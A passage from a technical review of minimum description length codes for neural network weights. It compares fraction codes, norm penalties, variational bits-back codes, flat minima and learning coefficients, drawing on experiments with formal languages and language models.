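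Under the fraction code, a weight with k binary digits after the point takes up to 4k + 5 bits. Hiding a text in a weight therefore takes about four times as many bits as sending it openly. Storing a pattern can still shorten the total code if the pattern recurs often enough. If a 100-bit pattern occurs 50 times in the data, a network that stores it once uses about 405 bits to do so and can save several thousand. Lan and colleagues want networks to memorise only when the data contain enough repetition to produce such a saving.

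### Finite precision and gradient descent

In practice, however, no weight has 24 million digits. A 32-bit weight holds at most 32 bits, and Boué needed special software for arithmetic with 120 decimal digits. Musat argues that assuming unlimited precision is unrealistic. Networks with arbitrary real-number weights can compute things that no computer program can, whereas actual hardware uses a fixed number of digits, and some language models use only the weights −1, 0 and 1. By some estimates, a biological synapse stores 4 to 5 bits. Musat proves that when weights are restricted to a fixed grid, a small enough norm does imply a short description.

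Abudy concedes that precision is limited but replies that a large network can spread the information over many weights. This is correct, though how much it matters depends on how fine the grid is.

Suppose a million examples have random labels of 0 or 1, and each example has its own input unit, which is 1 for that example and 0 for all the others. Weights lie on a grid with spacing 1/1,024. The weight from each input unit is 1/1,024 if the label is 1 and −1/1,024 if it is 0. The signal then passes through fourteen linear units in a row, each of which doubles it, and comes out as 16 or −16. A sigmoid, which turns this output into a probability, gives the correct label a probability within about one ten-millionth of 1. The network has memorised a million random bits, and its squared weights add up to 57, of which 56 comes from the fourteen doublings.

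With an L2 coefficient of 10^−4 on the mean loss, the penalty for the network that memorises noise is 0.0057 nats per example. Guessing the labels would give a loss of 0.693 nats, so the regularised objective is much lower for the network. Under the fraction code, each of the million weights takes 27 bits. Encoding them takes 27 million bits and saves only one million bits on the labels, so the MDL objective is higher for the network than for guessing.

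The L2 penalty works better on a coarser grid. If the only permitted weights are −1, 0 and 1, the same table adds a million to the sum of squares, so minimising the L2 objective also rules it out. For norm penalties, then, the fourth step of the argument holds only on a fine grid. Near zero, the 32-bit format is far finer than the grid of 1/1,024 in this example, because it keeps about 24 significant binary digits even for numbers as small as 10^−38. Information can also be stored in the pattern of which weights are zero, rather than in their digits, and Musat's proof stores a program this way.

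A second objection is that training would not find such networks, even if they exist. Lan and colleagues accept that gradient descent would most probably never arrive at the digits of a stored text. Boué's construction shows why, since every doubling also doubles the effect of a small change in the weight. By the hundredth digit, changes far too small for any training step to control greatly alter the output. Lan and colleagues answer that the solutions are still in the search space and that a better search might find them.

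This supports a claim about objectives, that a low norm does not guarantee that a network hasn't memorised its data. Showing that networks trained with L2 generalise badly because they hide information in small digits would need evidence from trained networks. Gradient descent can easily learn the table of a million signs, though, because it only has to push each weight in the direction of its own label.

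Lan and colleagues also describe a much more ordinary kind of overfitting, where a network learns probabilities that are accidents of the sample. Suppose an event has a true probability of 7/10 and happens 686 times in 1,000 training examples. Predicting 0.686 instead of 0.7 shortens the encoding of the data by 0.67 bits. If the network holds this probability directly as a weight, the square of the weight also falls, from 0.49 to 0.47, so the loss and the L2 penalty are both lower at the accidental value. Under the fraction code, 7/10 takes 17 bits and 0.686, which is 343/500, takes 39. The 22 extra bits exceed the saving on the data unless the sample is more than thirty times larger and still shows the same frequency, which would then be good evidence against 7/10.

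An ordinary search algorithm can arrive at 0.686, so this seems a better argument for the fraction code than the example of the novel, but it assumes that the true value is a short fraction.

### Which numbers are simple

Abudy appeals to intuition to defend coding weights as fractions. One tenth is a simple number, but it has no exact binary form, so a code based on binary digits after the point would make it complex. The nearest value that a 32-bit weight can hold is 13,421,773/134,217,728, which takes 107 bits under the fraction code, while 1/10 takes 13. Conversely, 511/512 has only nine binary digits after the point but takes 41 bits as a fraction.

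It isn't obvious why this intuition should apply to a network's weights. The preference for 1/10 makes sense if the rule behind the data involves counting or simple ratios, as it does in the formal languages that Lan and colleagues study. In other cases the same preference can make a useful weight harder to encode. The output layer of their hand-built LSTM holds logarithms of probabilities, because its last step, the softmax, applies an exponential. A probability of 3/10 takes 15 bits, but its natural logarithm is about −1.204, and the closest fraction with a denominator up to 1,000 is −909/755, which takes 43 bits. The logarithm is simple by the standard of Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can print it to any number of digits, but the fraction code can't express it that way.

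The code also gives different lengths to networks that compute the same function. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit with incoming weights of 1 and 2 and an outgoing weight of 1 uses 7 + 9 + 7 = 23 bits. Tripling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing weight by three gives weights of 3, 6 and 1/3. The function is the same, but the length is now 29 bits.

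Norm penalties have the same defect. Tripling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing one by three raises the sum of squares from 6 to 45. Multiplying the incoming weights by about 0.669 and dividing the outgoing one by the same number gives the smallest sum, 4.47. The weights are then very nearly 430/643, 860/643 and 643/430. These fractions compute exactly the same function as the original weights, but they take 125 bits. An L2 penalty therefore pulls the network away from its 23-bit form towards a 125-bit one.

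So |H| is the length of one particular network, and the complexity of the function is at most the length of the shortest network that computes it. The difference matters a great deal when somebody trains a network by other means and measures |H| afterwards, but not when a search minimises |H|, since the search will drop the 125-bit form in favour of the 23-bit one.

Such measurements are common because gradient descent cannot minimise |H|. Moving a weight from 0.5 to 0.501 lengthens its codeword from 9 bits to 41, and the lengths in between vary erratically, so there is no gradient to follow. Lan and colleagues therefore trained networks with the usual objectives, replaced every weight with the closest fraction whose denominator is at most 1,000, and added up the codeword lengths.

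This rounding removes some of the information that the code is supposed to detect. About 304,000 fractions between 0 and 1 have denominators up to 1,000, so a rounded weight in that range can carry at most 18.2 bits, however many it carried before. Even 0.02234 becomes 21/940, which takes 33 bits instead of 57.

Nearly every trained weight looks complex under this code. For a value picked at random between 0 and 1, the closest permitted fraction has a denominator above 511 nearly two thirds of the time, and the codeword averages about 38 bits. An LSTM with 108 such weights takes around 4,000 bits, even if a network of a few hundred bits could do the same thing. Lan and colleagues read the long code of their best trained network as a sign of "overinformative weights". They may be right, since that network did fail on long strings, but almost any set of weights not chosen to be simple fractions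 would have had a code of similar length.

The underlying problem is that the code counts every digit the sender states, whether or not the function depends on it. If training leaves a gate's bias at 113.7, the gate is as firmly open as it would be at 127, but the bias takes 33 bits instead of 19. Abudy and colleagues ran gradient descent with no regulariser, starting from a network that solves the a's and b's task exactly. The weights went from 274 bits to 5,524, while the L2 penalty rose only from 719 to 729 and the code for the training strings became less than 3 bits shorter. On test strings the loss rose from 0.1% above the optimum to 0.2%. Very little of those 5,250 extra bits can be memorised data. Most of them must be digits that the training steps happened to leave behind, and a sender could have rounded many of them away with little effect on the predictions.

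## Codes that charge for the precision a weight needs

If a gate works equally well with any bias between 100 and 130, a sender should not need 33 bits to send 113.7. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp proposed a code that avoids this waste. Training finds a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each weight, and the network has to predict well even when Gaussian noise of size σ disturbs the weight. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise takes few bits, whatever the digits of its mean.

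### The bits-back argument

The bits-back argument shows that the sender need not transmit either μ or σ for a noisy weight, so the noise does not add the digits of σ to the message.

1. The sender and receiver agree on a prior P and a fine grid with spacing t. After training, the sender has a distribution Q for each weight.
2. The sender picks a precise value w from Q, using a string of random bits to make the choice. A value with probability t × Q(w) uses up −log2(t × Q(w)) bits of the string.
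3. The sender transmits w with the code that belongs to the prior, which takes −log2(t × P(w)) bits.
4. The sender transmits the labels, encoded with the network that has these precise weights.
5. The receiver now has the inputs and the labels, which is everything the sender trained on. The receiver runs the same training procedure, arrives at the same Q, and works out which random bits would have selected w.

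The string of random bits could be another message that the sender wanted to transmit anyway. The receiver has it now, so its length comes off the bill. The net length of the weight is

−log2(t × P(w)) + log2(t × Q(w)) = log2(Q(w)/P(w))

The average of this quantity over Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, and the spacing t cancels. A code that transmits a distribution over weights in this way is a variational code. Graves notes that bits-back coding began as a thought experiment but that an actual compression scheme has since used it.

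Suppose μ is 0.5, σ is 0.1, the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and width 1, and the grid spacing is 1/1,024. Selecting w = 0.55 uses 8.18 random bits and its codeword takes 11.54 bits, so the net length is 3.36 bits. The average net length over all the values the sender might have picked is 2.79 bits. On a grid 1,024 times finer, the selection and the codeword would each take ten more bits, so the difference would stay the same.

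For a Gaussian Q and a Gaussian prior of width s centred on zero, the average works out as

bits = log2(s/σ) + (σ² + μ² − s²)/(2s² ln 2)

The part with μ² is the L2 penalty. The first term is new and adds one bit every time σ halves. The table keeps μ at 0.5 and s at 1.

| Noise σ | Bits for the weight | Curvature at which this noise is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.42 | 999,999 |
| 0.01 | 6.10 | 9,999 |
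| 0.1 | 2.79 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0 |

The last column follows from weighing the weight against the data. Let h be the curvature of |D:H| at its minimum, meaning its second derivative with respect to the weight, in nats. Noise of size σ then adds about hσ²/2 nats to the encoding of the data. Adding this to the length of the weight and minimising over σ gives

σ² = 1/(h + 1/s²)

With a curvature of 99, raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.5 would shorten the code for the weight by 2 bits but lengthen the code for the data by 17 bits.

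This code removes two weaknesses of the Gaussian code behind L2. The Gaussian code added a constant 11.3 bits for every weight, used or not, whereas an unused weight can now have mean 0 and noise s, which takes exactly 0 bits. The Gaussian code also allowed information to be hidden in the later digits of small weights. Noise now erases those digits unless σ is small, and a small σ takes more bits. For the network that memorised a million random labels in weights of 1/1,024 and −1/1,024, each weight takes 1.18 bits even if s is 1/1,024 and σ is half that. Sending the labels directly would take only one bit each.

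### 105 peptides

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on a task with very little training data. The network had to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 numbers describing each one, with 105 molecules for training and 420 for testing. It had four hidden units and 521 weights. The prior over the weights was a mixture of five Gaussians that adapted during training.

They divided the squared error on the test molecules by the error from always guessing the average. Without noise or a penalty, the network overfitted badly and scored 0.967. Of five runs with noisy weights, the one with the shortest total description length scored 0.286. Weight decay scored 0.317 when they chose its coefficient on part of the training data, and 0.291 when they chose it on the test data, which they admit is cheating. Linear regression with an L2 penalty, also tuned on the test data, scored 0.291.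 So on this one small task, the network with noisy weights did only slightly better than weight decay or a linear model.

The experiment also produced evidence against the objective. When training counted the full length of the weights from the start, it quickly made all the weights equal and used the output bias to predict the average. That network scored about 1.0, so it had learned nothing, yet its total description length was lower than that of the network that scored 0.286. Hinton and van Camp got the better network only by counting 5% of the weight length at first and gradually raising this to 100%. They call the result "a serious embarrassment" for the MDL principle or for their way of describing weights.

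The code for the weights seems the more likely cause. Under an adaptive prior, 520 identical weights take almost no bits to describe, so a useful network has a shorter message only if it saves more bits on the 105 outputs than its varied weights take to describe. The code also overstates how much information those weights contain, because it adds noise to each weight independently, although an error in one weight can often compensate for an error in another. A code with correlated noise might have given the useful network the shorter message.

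### Training by sampling

Hinton and van Camp could calculate the exact effect of the noise only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Graves (2011) replaced the calculation with sampling, which works for almost any network that gradient descent can train. The loss is the expected code length of the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the weights.

For each training example, the program sets every weight to μ plus σ times a fresh random number and computes the slope of the loss at those weights in the usual way. This slope serves as the gradient for μ. The gradient for σ² is half the second derivative of the loss, and Graves approximates that second derivative by the square of the slope. The weight code adds μ/s² to the gradient for μ and ½(1/s² − 1/σ²) to the gradient for σ². One random draw per example is usually enough.

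The noise stops changing when

1/σ² = 1/s² + the sum of the squared slopes over all examples

This is the earlier formula for the best σ, with squared slopes in place of the curvature. A weight that strongly affects the loss ends up with little noise, while a weight with no effect returns to the prior and takes no bits.

On the speech task, learning the noise for each weight gave an error rate of 23.8%, compared with 25.4% for the best result with an L1 or L2 penalty. Fixing the noise at 0.075 but still learning the prior gave 24.7%. The comparison slightly favours these two networks, because they needed no held-out data to decide when to stop training and so used all 3,696 utterances instead of 3,512. The network with learned noise also compressed the training labels to 29% of their original length.

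Both of these networks adapted the width of the prior, which had failed badly with L1 and L2. They probably avoided the problem because the Kullback–Leibler divergence depends only on the ratios μ/s and σ/s. Shrinking the weights, the noise and the prior together doesn't reduce the divergence, so there is no runaway shrinkage.

The learned noise also indicates which weights to delete. Graves removes a weight if |μ|/σ, the size of its mean divided by its noise, is below a threshold, and suggests 0.83 as a safe value. At that threshold, a weight with a mean of 0.5 is removed if its noise is 1 but kept if its noise is 0.1.

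### Flat minima

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994), in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, expressed the same idea geometrically, in terms of the shape of the training loss over all possible weight settings. The sender needs many digits to specify weights that lie inside a narrow minimum, but only a few for a wide one. For instance, if any value from 0.3 to 0.7 will do for a weight, the sender can send 0.5.

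Hochreiter and Schmidhuber fix a tolerable error and, around each acceptable setting of the weights, draw a box with sides parallel to the weight axes, within which the error stays tolerable. If the box extends Δᵢ from its centre along the axis of weight i, describing the weights takes −Σᵢ log₂ Δᵢ bits. Their algorithm minimises the training error plus a multiple of this sum, and its running time is within a constant factor of that of ordinary training.

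Hochreiter and Schmidhuber say their method has an advantage over Hinton and van Camp's because it doesn't require choosing a good prior. But their formula in effect uses a uniform prior, since it contains Δ but not the size of the weight. This matters in their first experiment, where a network was trained on 200 noisy points to classify points as left or right of a line. The lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Over ten runs, ordinary training exceeded this limit by an average of 1.22 percentage points, and the search for flat minima exceeded it by 0.08. The flat networks used a single hidden unit with an incoming weight of 30 or −30. Such a weight would take about 660 bits under a Gaussian code of width 1. But the unit is fully on or off for nearly all inputs, so the weight's exact value hardly matters, and it counts as simple when the code charges for precision.

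### The same function at a sharper minimum

The width of a minimum depends on how the function is parameterised. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) based their objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* on the rescaling of ReLU units, which changes the weights but not the function.

The smallest example has one incoming weight a, one outgoing weight b, and a loss of (ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (0.01, 100) compute the same function, with zero loss. Raising a by 0.01 increases the loss to 0.0001 at the first setting and to 1 at the second. The curvature in the direction of a is 2 at the first setting and 20,000 at the second, and more extreme rescaling can make it arbitrarily large. A flat minimum that generalises well therefore has arbitrarily sharp counterparts that generalise equally well, because they compute the same function.

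Measuring volume instead of curvature does not help. The settings where ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1 form a strip that gets thinner as a grows but never ends, and every doubling of a adds the same area, about 0.14, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose weight matrices are not zero. By this measure, all these minima are equally flat. Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, uses the same example and concludes that being a flat global minimum of an overparametrised ReLU network "has no meaning" as things stand.

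One solution, from *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020), is to multiply the curvature by products of the weights, so that the scale cancels. In the small example, a² times the curvature is 2 at both settings. The paper proves this invariance for whole layers and for single neurons. Another solution is to use Fisher information, which measures the length of a step by how much it changes the predictions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) credits Jang and colleagues with a measure of this kind that rescaling leaves unchanged.

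Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, point out that the objection leaves out weight decay. The rescaled network has the same loss but a different L2 penalty, so it is no longer a minimum of the training objective. They propose measuring flatness by summing h/(h + λ) over all directions, where h is the curvature of the mean loss and λ is the weight decay coefficient. A sharply curved direction adds nearly 1 to the sum and a flat one adds nearly 0, so the total is an effective number of weights. As λ approaches zero, it becomes the number of directions with nonzero curvature, which rescaling cannot change.

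The variational code has a similar defence. Dinh and colleagues observe that the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not depend on how the weights are parameterised, whereas flatness does. This is true if the prior changes along with the weights. With a fixed Gaussian prior of width 1, two weights of 1 with noise of 0.1 take 6.7 bits, but rescaled to 3 and 1/3, with noise of 0.3 and 0.033, they take 11.8. The precision terms cancel, since one weight needs log2 3 more bits and the other log2 3 fewer. The whole difference comes from the squared terms, as it would with an L2 penalty. The fixed prior therefore sets one scale for the network, and the sender can't make a function look simpler or more complex than it is at that scale.

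In practice, flatness is still a poor indicator of which function a network computes. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that rescaling a network during training made its sharpness jump. The steep slopes disrupted the next few steps, but training then returned to almost the same function. Even without rescaling, sharpness kept falling after the network had fitted all its training data, although the function no longer changed.

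### What replaces the parameter count

The formula for the best noise leads to a standard result in MDL. When the noise is small, a weight takes about ½ log2(h s²) bits plus terms that do not grow with the data. The curvature h of the total loss is proportional to the number of examples N, so every doubling of the data adds half a bit per weight. For W weights, the model takes about

(W/2) × log2 N

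bits. This is the penalty of the Bayesian information criterion, now derived from precision.

The derivation assumes that every direction has some curvature and that different weight settings give different predictions. Statisticians call models that meet these conditions regular, and neural networks are not. Rescaling a ReLU unit already gives a curve of equivalent settings, and on a particular dataset there are many more. *Flat oceans* (2026) constructs sets of nearly equivalent settings and finds large ones that emerge during training and persist. In one small ReLU network, the weights could move about 300 times further along these directions than along typical ones. The classical formula contains the logarithm of the curvature, so it breaks down where the curvature is zero.

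Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for such models, starts from volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, inside some bounded region. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as a power of it:

V(ε) ∝ ε^Λ

The exponent Λ is the learning coefficient. Naming a setting inside this volume takes about Λ × log2(1/ε) bits, so halving the tolerance ε adds Λ bits. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) illustrates this with losses that have two weights, u and v.

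| Loss | Learning coefficient Λ | Extra bits for a tolerance 1,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | 10 |
| u² (v has no effect) | 1/2 | 5 |
| u²v⁴ | 1/4 | 2.5 |

The first loss is regular, and its coefficient is half the number of weights, as in the classical formula. The second has one weight that doesn't affect the loss. In the third, both weights affect the loss, but the coefficient is even smaller because the low-loss region spreads out along both axes, so counting the weights that affect the loss would not give the right coefficient.

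Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, built a two-part code on this basis. The sender and receiver agree on a finite list of probability distributions, spaced so that everything the network can express is within ε of some entry. An entry gets a short codeword if a large volume of weight settings produces it. With N examples, the best ε is proportional to 1/N, since the data cannot justify a finer list, and a coarser one would lengthen the encoding of the data. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the message then exceeds the shortest possible one, which would require knowing the true distribution, by

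Λ log N − (m − 1) log log N

plus an amount that stays bounded as N grows. The whole number m is 1 in all three examples above. So Λ replaces W/2. For networks it is smaller than W/2, often much smaller, and it depends on the data as well as the architecture.

This code assigns a length to a function and pools all the weight settings that compute it. Rescaling a layer changes the volume around a setting by a constant factor but does not change the exponent. Furman and Lau checked this by rescaling two adjacent layers over eight orders of magnitude. Their estimate of Λ stayed the same within statistical error, as long as they adjusted the estimator's step sizes to match.

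The formula also describes how the preferred solution changes with the amount of data. Suppose one solution has a coefficient of 10, and another has a coefficient of 100 but a loss lower by 0.01 nats per example. The first gives the shorter message up to about 104,000 examples, and the second does beyond that, because its better fit outweighs its extra complexity.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from a distribution the network can express exactly. It also assumes that the loss is an analytic function of the weights, which the kink in a ReLU unit generally rules out. A more practical limitation is that Λ measures how fast the volume shrinks but not how large it is to begin with. A weight that must be accurate to within 0.1 and one that must be accurate to within a millionth both add ½ to Λ, although the second needs about 17 more bits. The formula puts those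 extra bits in the bounded remainder.

### Rounding language models

Researchers estimate Λ for a trained network by perturbing its weights at random, favouring settings with low loss, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2025) proposed a version of this method that works on large networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. Furman and Lau found it accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights, but these were linear networks, the only deep ones whose true Λ is known.

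Urdshals and colleagues then tested whether networks with a higher estimated coefficient are harder to compress. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, saved at many points during training. For each saved model, they looked for the fewest evenly spaced values to which the weights could be rounded while keeping the increase in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose approximately linearly with the estimated Λ, with an R² of at least 0.98.

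Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly fell as Λ rose, but for the largest model the relation flattened late in training. Adding noise proportional to each weight gave the expected result, but adding noise of the same size to all weights did not, perhaps because the weights change size during training. Deleting attention heads (the units that move information between words) gave curves too irregular to compare.

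The close fit for rounding is limited evidence, because the fits leave out part of training and any two measures that rise during training, as these do, would correlate. The estimates of Λ are also far too low in absolute terms, in the hundreds even for models with billions of weights. By the formula that links Λ to rounding, a coefficient of 500 in the largest model would mean less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight, whereas choosing between two values takes a whole bit. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values and sensitivity to the estimator's settings among the open problems. Their experiments support using Λ to compare stages of one training run, but not to count bits.

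### Vague numbers and tidy numbers

A low learning coefficient does not imply a short program either. *Simple versus short* (2024) considers programs for a machine that has a small probability δ of misreading a given symbol of its code at each reading. If a single misreading can spoil the output, the loss grows as δ², and the symbol adds ½ to Λ. If the program recovers from any single misreading, the loss grows only as δ⁴, and the symbol adds ¼. A long program with error correction can therefore have a lower coefficient than a short one without it.

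Unlike the fraction code, which makes a weight simple if its numerator and denominator are small, the codes in this family make a weight simple if it needs little precision. For example, a recurrent unit can store a count by multiplying it by a weight of 1 at every step. Under the fraction code, this weight takes 7 bits, and no weight takes fewer. Under a variational code, the same weight is complex because errors in it compound. If it were 1.0001, a count of 100 would grow to 110.5 within 1,000 steps. To keep the count within half a unit over those steps, the weight has to be accurate to about five millionths. With noise of one millionth and a Gaussian prior of width 1, it takes 19.9 bits.

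A smooth prior gives a weight of 1 practically the same probability as 1.0001, so at the same precision the codeword for 1 is practically no shorter. A mixture prior with a narrow component at 1 would shorten that codeword, but someone would have to set the component by hand or learn it during training. Without it, the weight needs another 3.3 bits when the strings are ten times as long, although the counting rule is the same.

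## Experiments that start from a correct network

Counting tasks have also provided the most direct comparisons between the fraction code and norm penalties. A trained network may miscount because the objective gives a wrong network a better score than the correct one, or because training never reached the correct network even though it has the best score.

Abudy separates these explanations by starting the search at a golden network, one already known to solve the task exactly. If the search moves to a network that scores better on the objective but predicts new data worse, the problem is the objective, because the search started from a correct network. One such network is enough to show this, without examining every possible network. If the search stays at the golden network, that is weaker evidence in favour of the objective, because the search may have missed a network that scores better.

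### Languages with a known best score

The test needs tasks with a known exact solution, and formal languages provide them. A grammar generates strings with stated probabilities, and the network predicts each next symbol as it reads a string. In Abudy's version of aⁿbⁿ (some number of a's followed by the same number of b's), each a is followed by another a with probability 0.7 or by the first b with probability 0.3. Encoding this choice takes 0.88 bits on average, and a string contains 3.33 such choices on average. Everything after the first b is determined. The minimum average code length is therefore 2.94 bits per string, whereas the minimum for ordinary English text is unknown. A network reaches 2.94 bits only if its probabilities match the grammar's.

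| Language | Example | What the network has to track | Origin of the golden network |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | aaabbb | One count | MDL search |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | aaabbbccc | Two counts | MDL search |
| Dyck-1 | (())() | One count | MDL search |
| Dyck-2 | [()]() | A stack of open brackets | Built by hand |
| Arithmetic | ((1+1)+1) | A stack of unfinished sums | Built by hand |
| Toy-English | dogs chase dogs dogs chase | Nested clauses | Built by hand |

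Abudy reports the gap, the percentage by which a network's cross-entropy on a test set exceeds the minimum. The test set contains every string up to some length, weighted by its probability. Accuracy would be less informative, because a network can rank the right symbol first every time and still assign the wrong probabilities.

Because of this weighting, failures on long strings barely change the gap. Strings with more than 24 a's have a combined probability of about 0.0002. Suppose a network gives zero probability to one correct symbol in each of them. Its loss would be infinite, but Abudy replaces zeros with 10^−10, so each such symbol takes 33 bits and the gap is only 0.2%. For the two bracket languages, the test strings have at most 10 symbols, although training strings could have up to 200, so the gap measures whether the probabilities are right on short strings and hardly tests whether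 the rule extends to long ones.

### Evolving networks

Because gradient descent cannot minimise |H| under the fraction code, *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* uses a genetic algorithm, which only has to compare total scores:

1. Generate a population of random networks with no hidden units.
2. Pick two of them at random and compute |H| + |D:H| for each.
3. Copy the better one with a random change, and put the copy in the place of the worse one.
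4. Repeat, and return the best network at the end.

A change to a network can add or remove a unit or a connection, alter the numerator or denominator of a weight, flip its sign, or replace an activation function. The search ran for 25,000 generations on 250 separate populations of 500 networks each, and the populations occasionally exchanged members. One run could therefore evaluate about three billion candidates.

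For aⁿbⁿ it found a network with one hidden unit, small enough to follow by hand. The unit keeps its previous value, adding 1 for every a and subtracting 1 for every b, because a has an input weight of 2 and the bias is −1. While a's arrive, the output for a is 7/3 and the output for b is 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. During the b's, the only positive outputs are the one for b and a constant of about three ten-millionths for the end of the string. When the counter reaches zero, the output for b does too, and the division turns the remaining constant into a probability of 1. This works for any number of a's, so the paper could prove that the network's probabilities are accurate to within a millionth for every string in the infinite language.

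The search also found networks with perfect accuracy on unseen lengths for several related languages, and one that adds binary numbers of any length. None of 84 configurations of standard recurrent networks reached 100% on these tests. On aⁿbⁿ, the best one correctly predicted 99.8% of the predictable symbols, but its cross-entropy was about twice the minimum.

Dyck-2 was the exception. After training on 20,000 strings, the best evolved network had a total description length of 148,497 bits, while an exact stack network designed by hand had 147,804. The exact network was therefore better under the objective, but the search didn't find it. The paper suggests that a partial stack may be useless, so that no series of small improvements leads to a complete one.

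The same paper repeated the genetic search on aⁿbⁿ with other objectives to isolate the role of the objective. The test strings here were longer than any in training, and their minimum cross-entropy was 0.258 bits per symbol.

| Objective | Hidden units | Connections | Test bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network length alone | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Data length alone | 126 | 299 | Infinite |
| Data length + L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
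| Data length + L2 | 6 | 33 | Infinite |
| MDL | 1 | 7 | 0.258 |

The first network guesses uniformly among three symbols, which takes log2 3 = 1.585 bits per symbol. The L1 network fitted the training data better than the MDL network by 0.005 bits per symbol. Even for 500 training strings, the larger of the paper's two sample sizes, this comes to only about 19 bits. The L1 network also has sixteen more connections, so any code that uses more than a bit or two for each connection would give it a longer total description than the MDL network. The L1 penalty depends only on the weights and adds nothing for the connection itself.

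### A hand-built LSTM and 3,360 trained ones

The evolved networks have unusual wiring and activation functions, so Lan and colleagues switched to LSTMs for the comparison. They compared the hand-built network for aⁿbⁿ, which has many weights of 127, with LSTMs of the same size trained by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations. The configurations differed in the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalty (none, L1 or L2), the stopping rule and dropout, which switches off random units during training.

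The best network, chosen by its loss on a validation set, was trained on 1,000 strings with early stopping and no penalty. On strings with up to 1,500 a's, it predicted 77.3% of the predictable symbols correctly, whereas the hand-built network predicted all of them. Its longest training string had 21 a's, and it handled every string with up to 72. At 73 it began to predict the end of the string one b too early. The longest validation string had 71 a's, so the validation loss could not have revealed this failure.

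Lan and colleagues then computed each objective at 2,601 points on a plane through each network, defined by two random directions in weight space. Around the hand-built network, the MDL objective was lowest at that network itself, while the L1 and L2 objectives were lowest elsewhere, usually at a network with lower test accuracy.

The MDL map is less informative than it looks, because a step in a random direction turns nearly every weight of 0 or 127 into a fraction with a long codeword, which adds thousands of bits to |H|. A hand-built network with the wrong counting rule, but with weights that were just as short to encode, would probably also have been the lowest point on its own map.

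The comparison between the two networks doesn't have this problem, but it treats the objectives unequally. For L1 and L2, Lan and colleagues averaged the cross-entropy over all predictions, which gives 0.358 for the hand-built network. At their smallest coefficient, 0.1, the L2 penalty for that network is about 37,000, so the objective ranks the networks almost entirely by weight size. With about 5,400 predictions, this coefficient corresponds to a Gaussian code of width 0.03, which puts a weight of 127 more than 4,000 widths from zero.

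The MDL totals must instead use the summed cross-entropy, which is correct for a two-part code. The hand-built network's total is 3,920 bits, of which its weights take only about 1,300 under the published code. The remaining 2,600 or so bits are far too many for an average but roughly match the length of the training strings. If the totals had used averaged cross-entropy as well, a network of zeros would have had a lower total than both.

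However, no coefficient would have given the hand-built network the lower L2 objective, because the best network trained without a penalty or early stopping had both a slightly lower average loss (0.357) and a smaller sum of squared weights (below 600). Yet that trained network's test accuracy was 65%. Exact counting in an LSTM needs large weights, so a norm penalty conflicts with exactness. Under MDL, the hand-built network's total was about 1,960 bits lower than the best trained network's. Nearly all of this difference came from |H|, and some of it reflects digits in the trained weights that nobody had tried to round away.

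### Free to change the wiring

Abudy's first experiment again used genetic search over networks of arbitrary shape, but included a golden network in the starting population. The training set had 500 strings. A control run had no regulariser and only limited |H| to about three times the golden network's. The last four columns give the gap on the test set in per cent, and an asterisk marks a network whose loss was infinite until Abudy replaced the zeros.

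| Language | Golden network, bits | MDL result, bits | MDL | L1 | L2 | Size limit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139 | 139 | 0.1 | 0.2* | 11.4* | 13.0* |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241 | 241 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2* | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 113 | 113 | 0.1 | 7.5* | 10.7* | 15.1* |
| Dyck-2 | 579 | 327 | 2.0 | 16.1* | 21.3* | 12.5* |
| Arithmetic | 967 | 431 | −0.4 | 1.0* | 1.4* | 7.0* |
| Toy-English | 870 | 414 | 2.0* | 12.6* | 21.0* | 39.4* |

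MDL has the smallest gap in every row, though its lead over L1 is negligible on aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Its lead is clearest on Dyck-2 and Toy-English.

The claim that MDL preserves golden networks needs qualifying. MDL returned a network of the original length only for the three languages whose golden networks came from earlier MDL searches. Those searches used the same objective, so it is unsurprising that the new search found nothing shorter. The three networks built by hand are a fairer test, and MDL replaced all of them with networks about half as long.

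Those replacements are good but not exact. The one for Toy-English gives zero probability to something the grammar allows. Each such symbol adds 33 bits, so a gap of 2.0% means this affects at most about one string in 400. The negative gap for Arithmetic also comes from an error in the network. No network can beat the minimum over the whole language, but the test set only includes strings of up to 40 symbols, so a network can score below the minimum by giving too much probability to short formulas.

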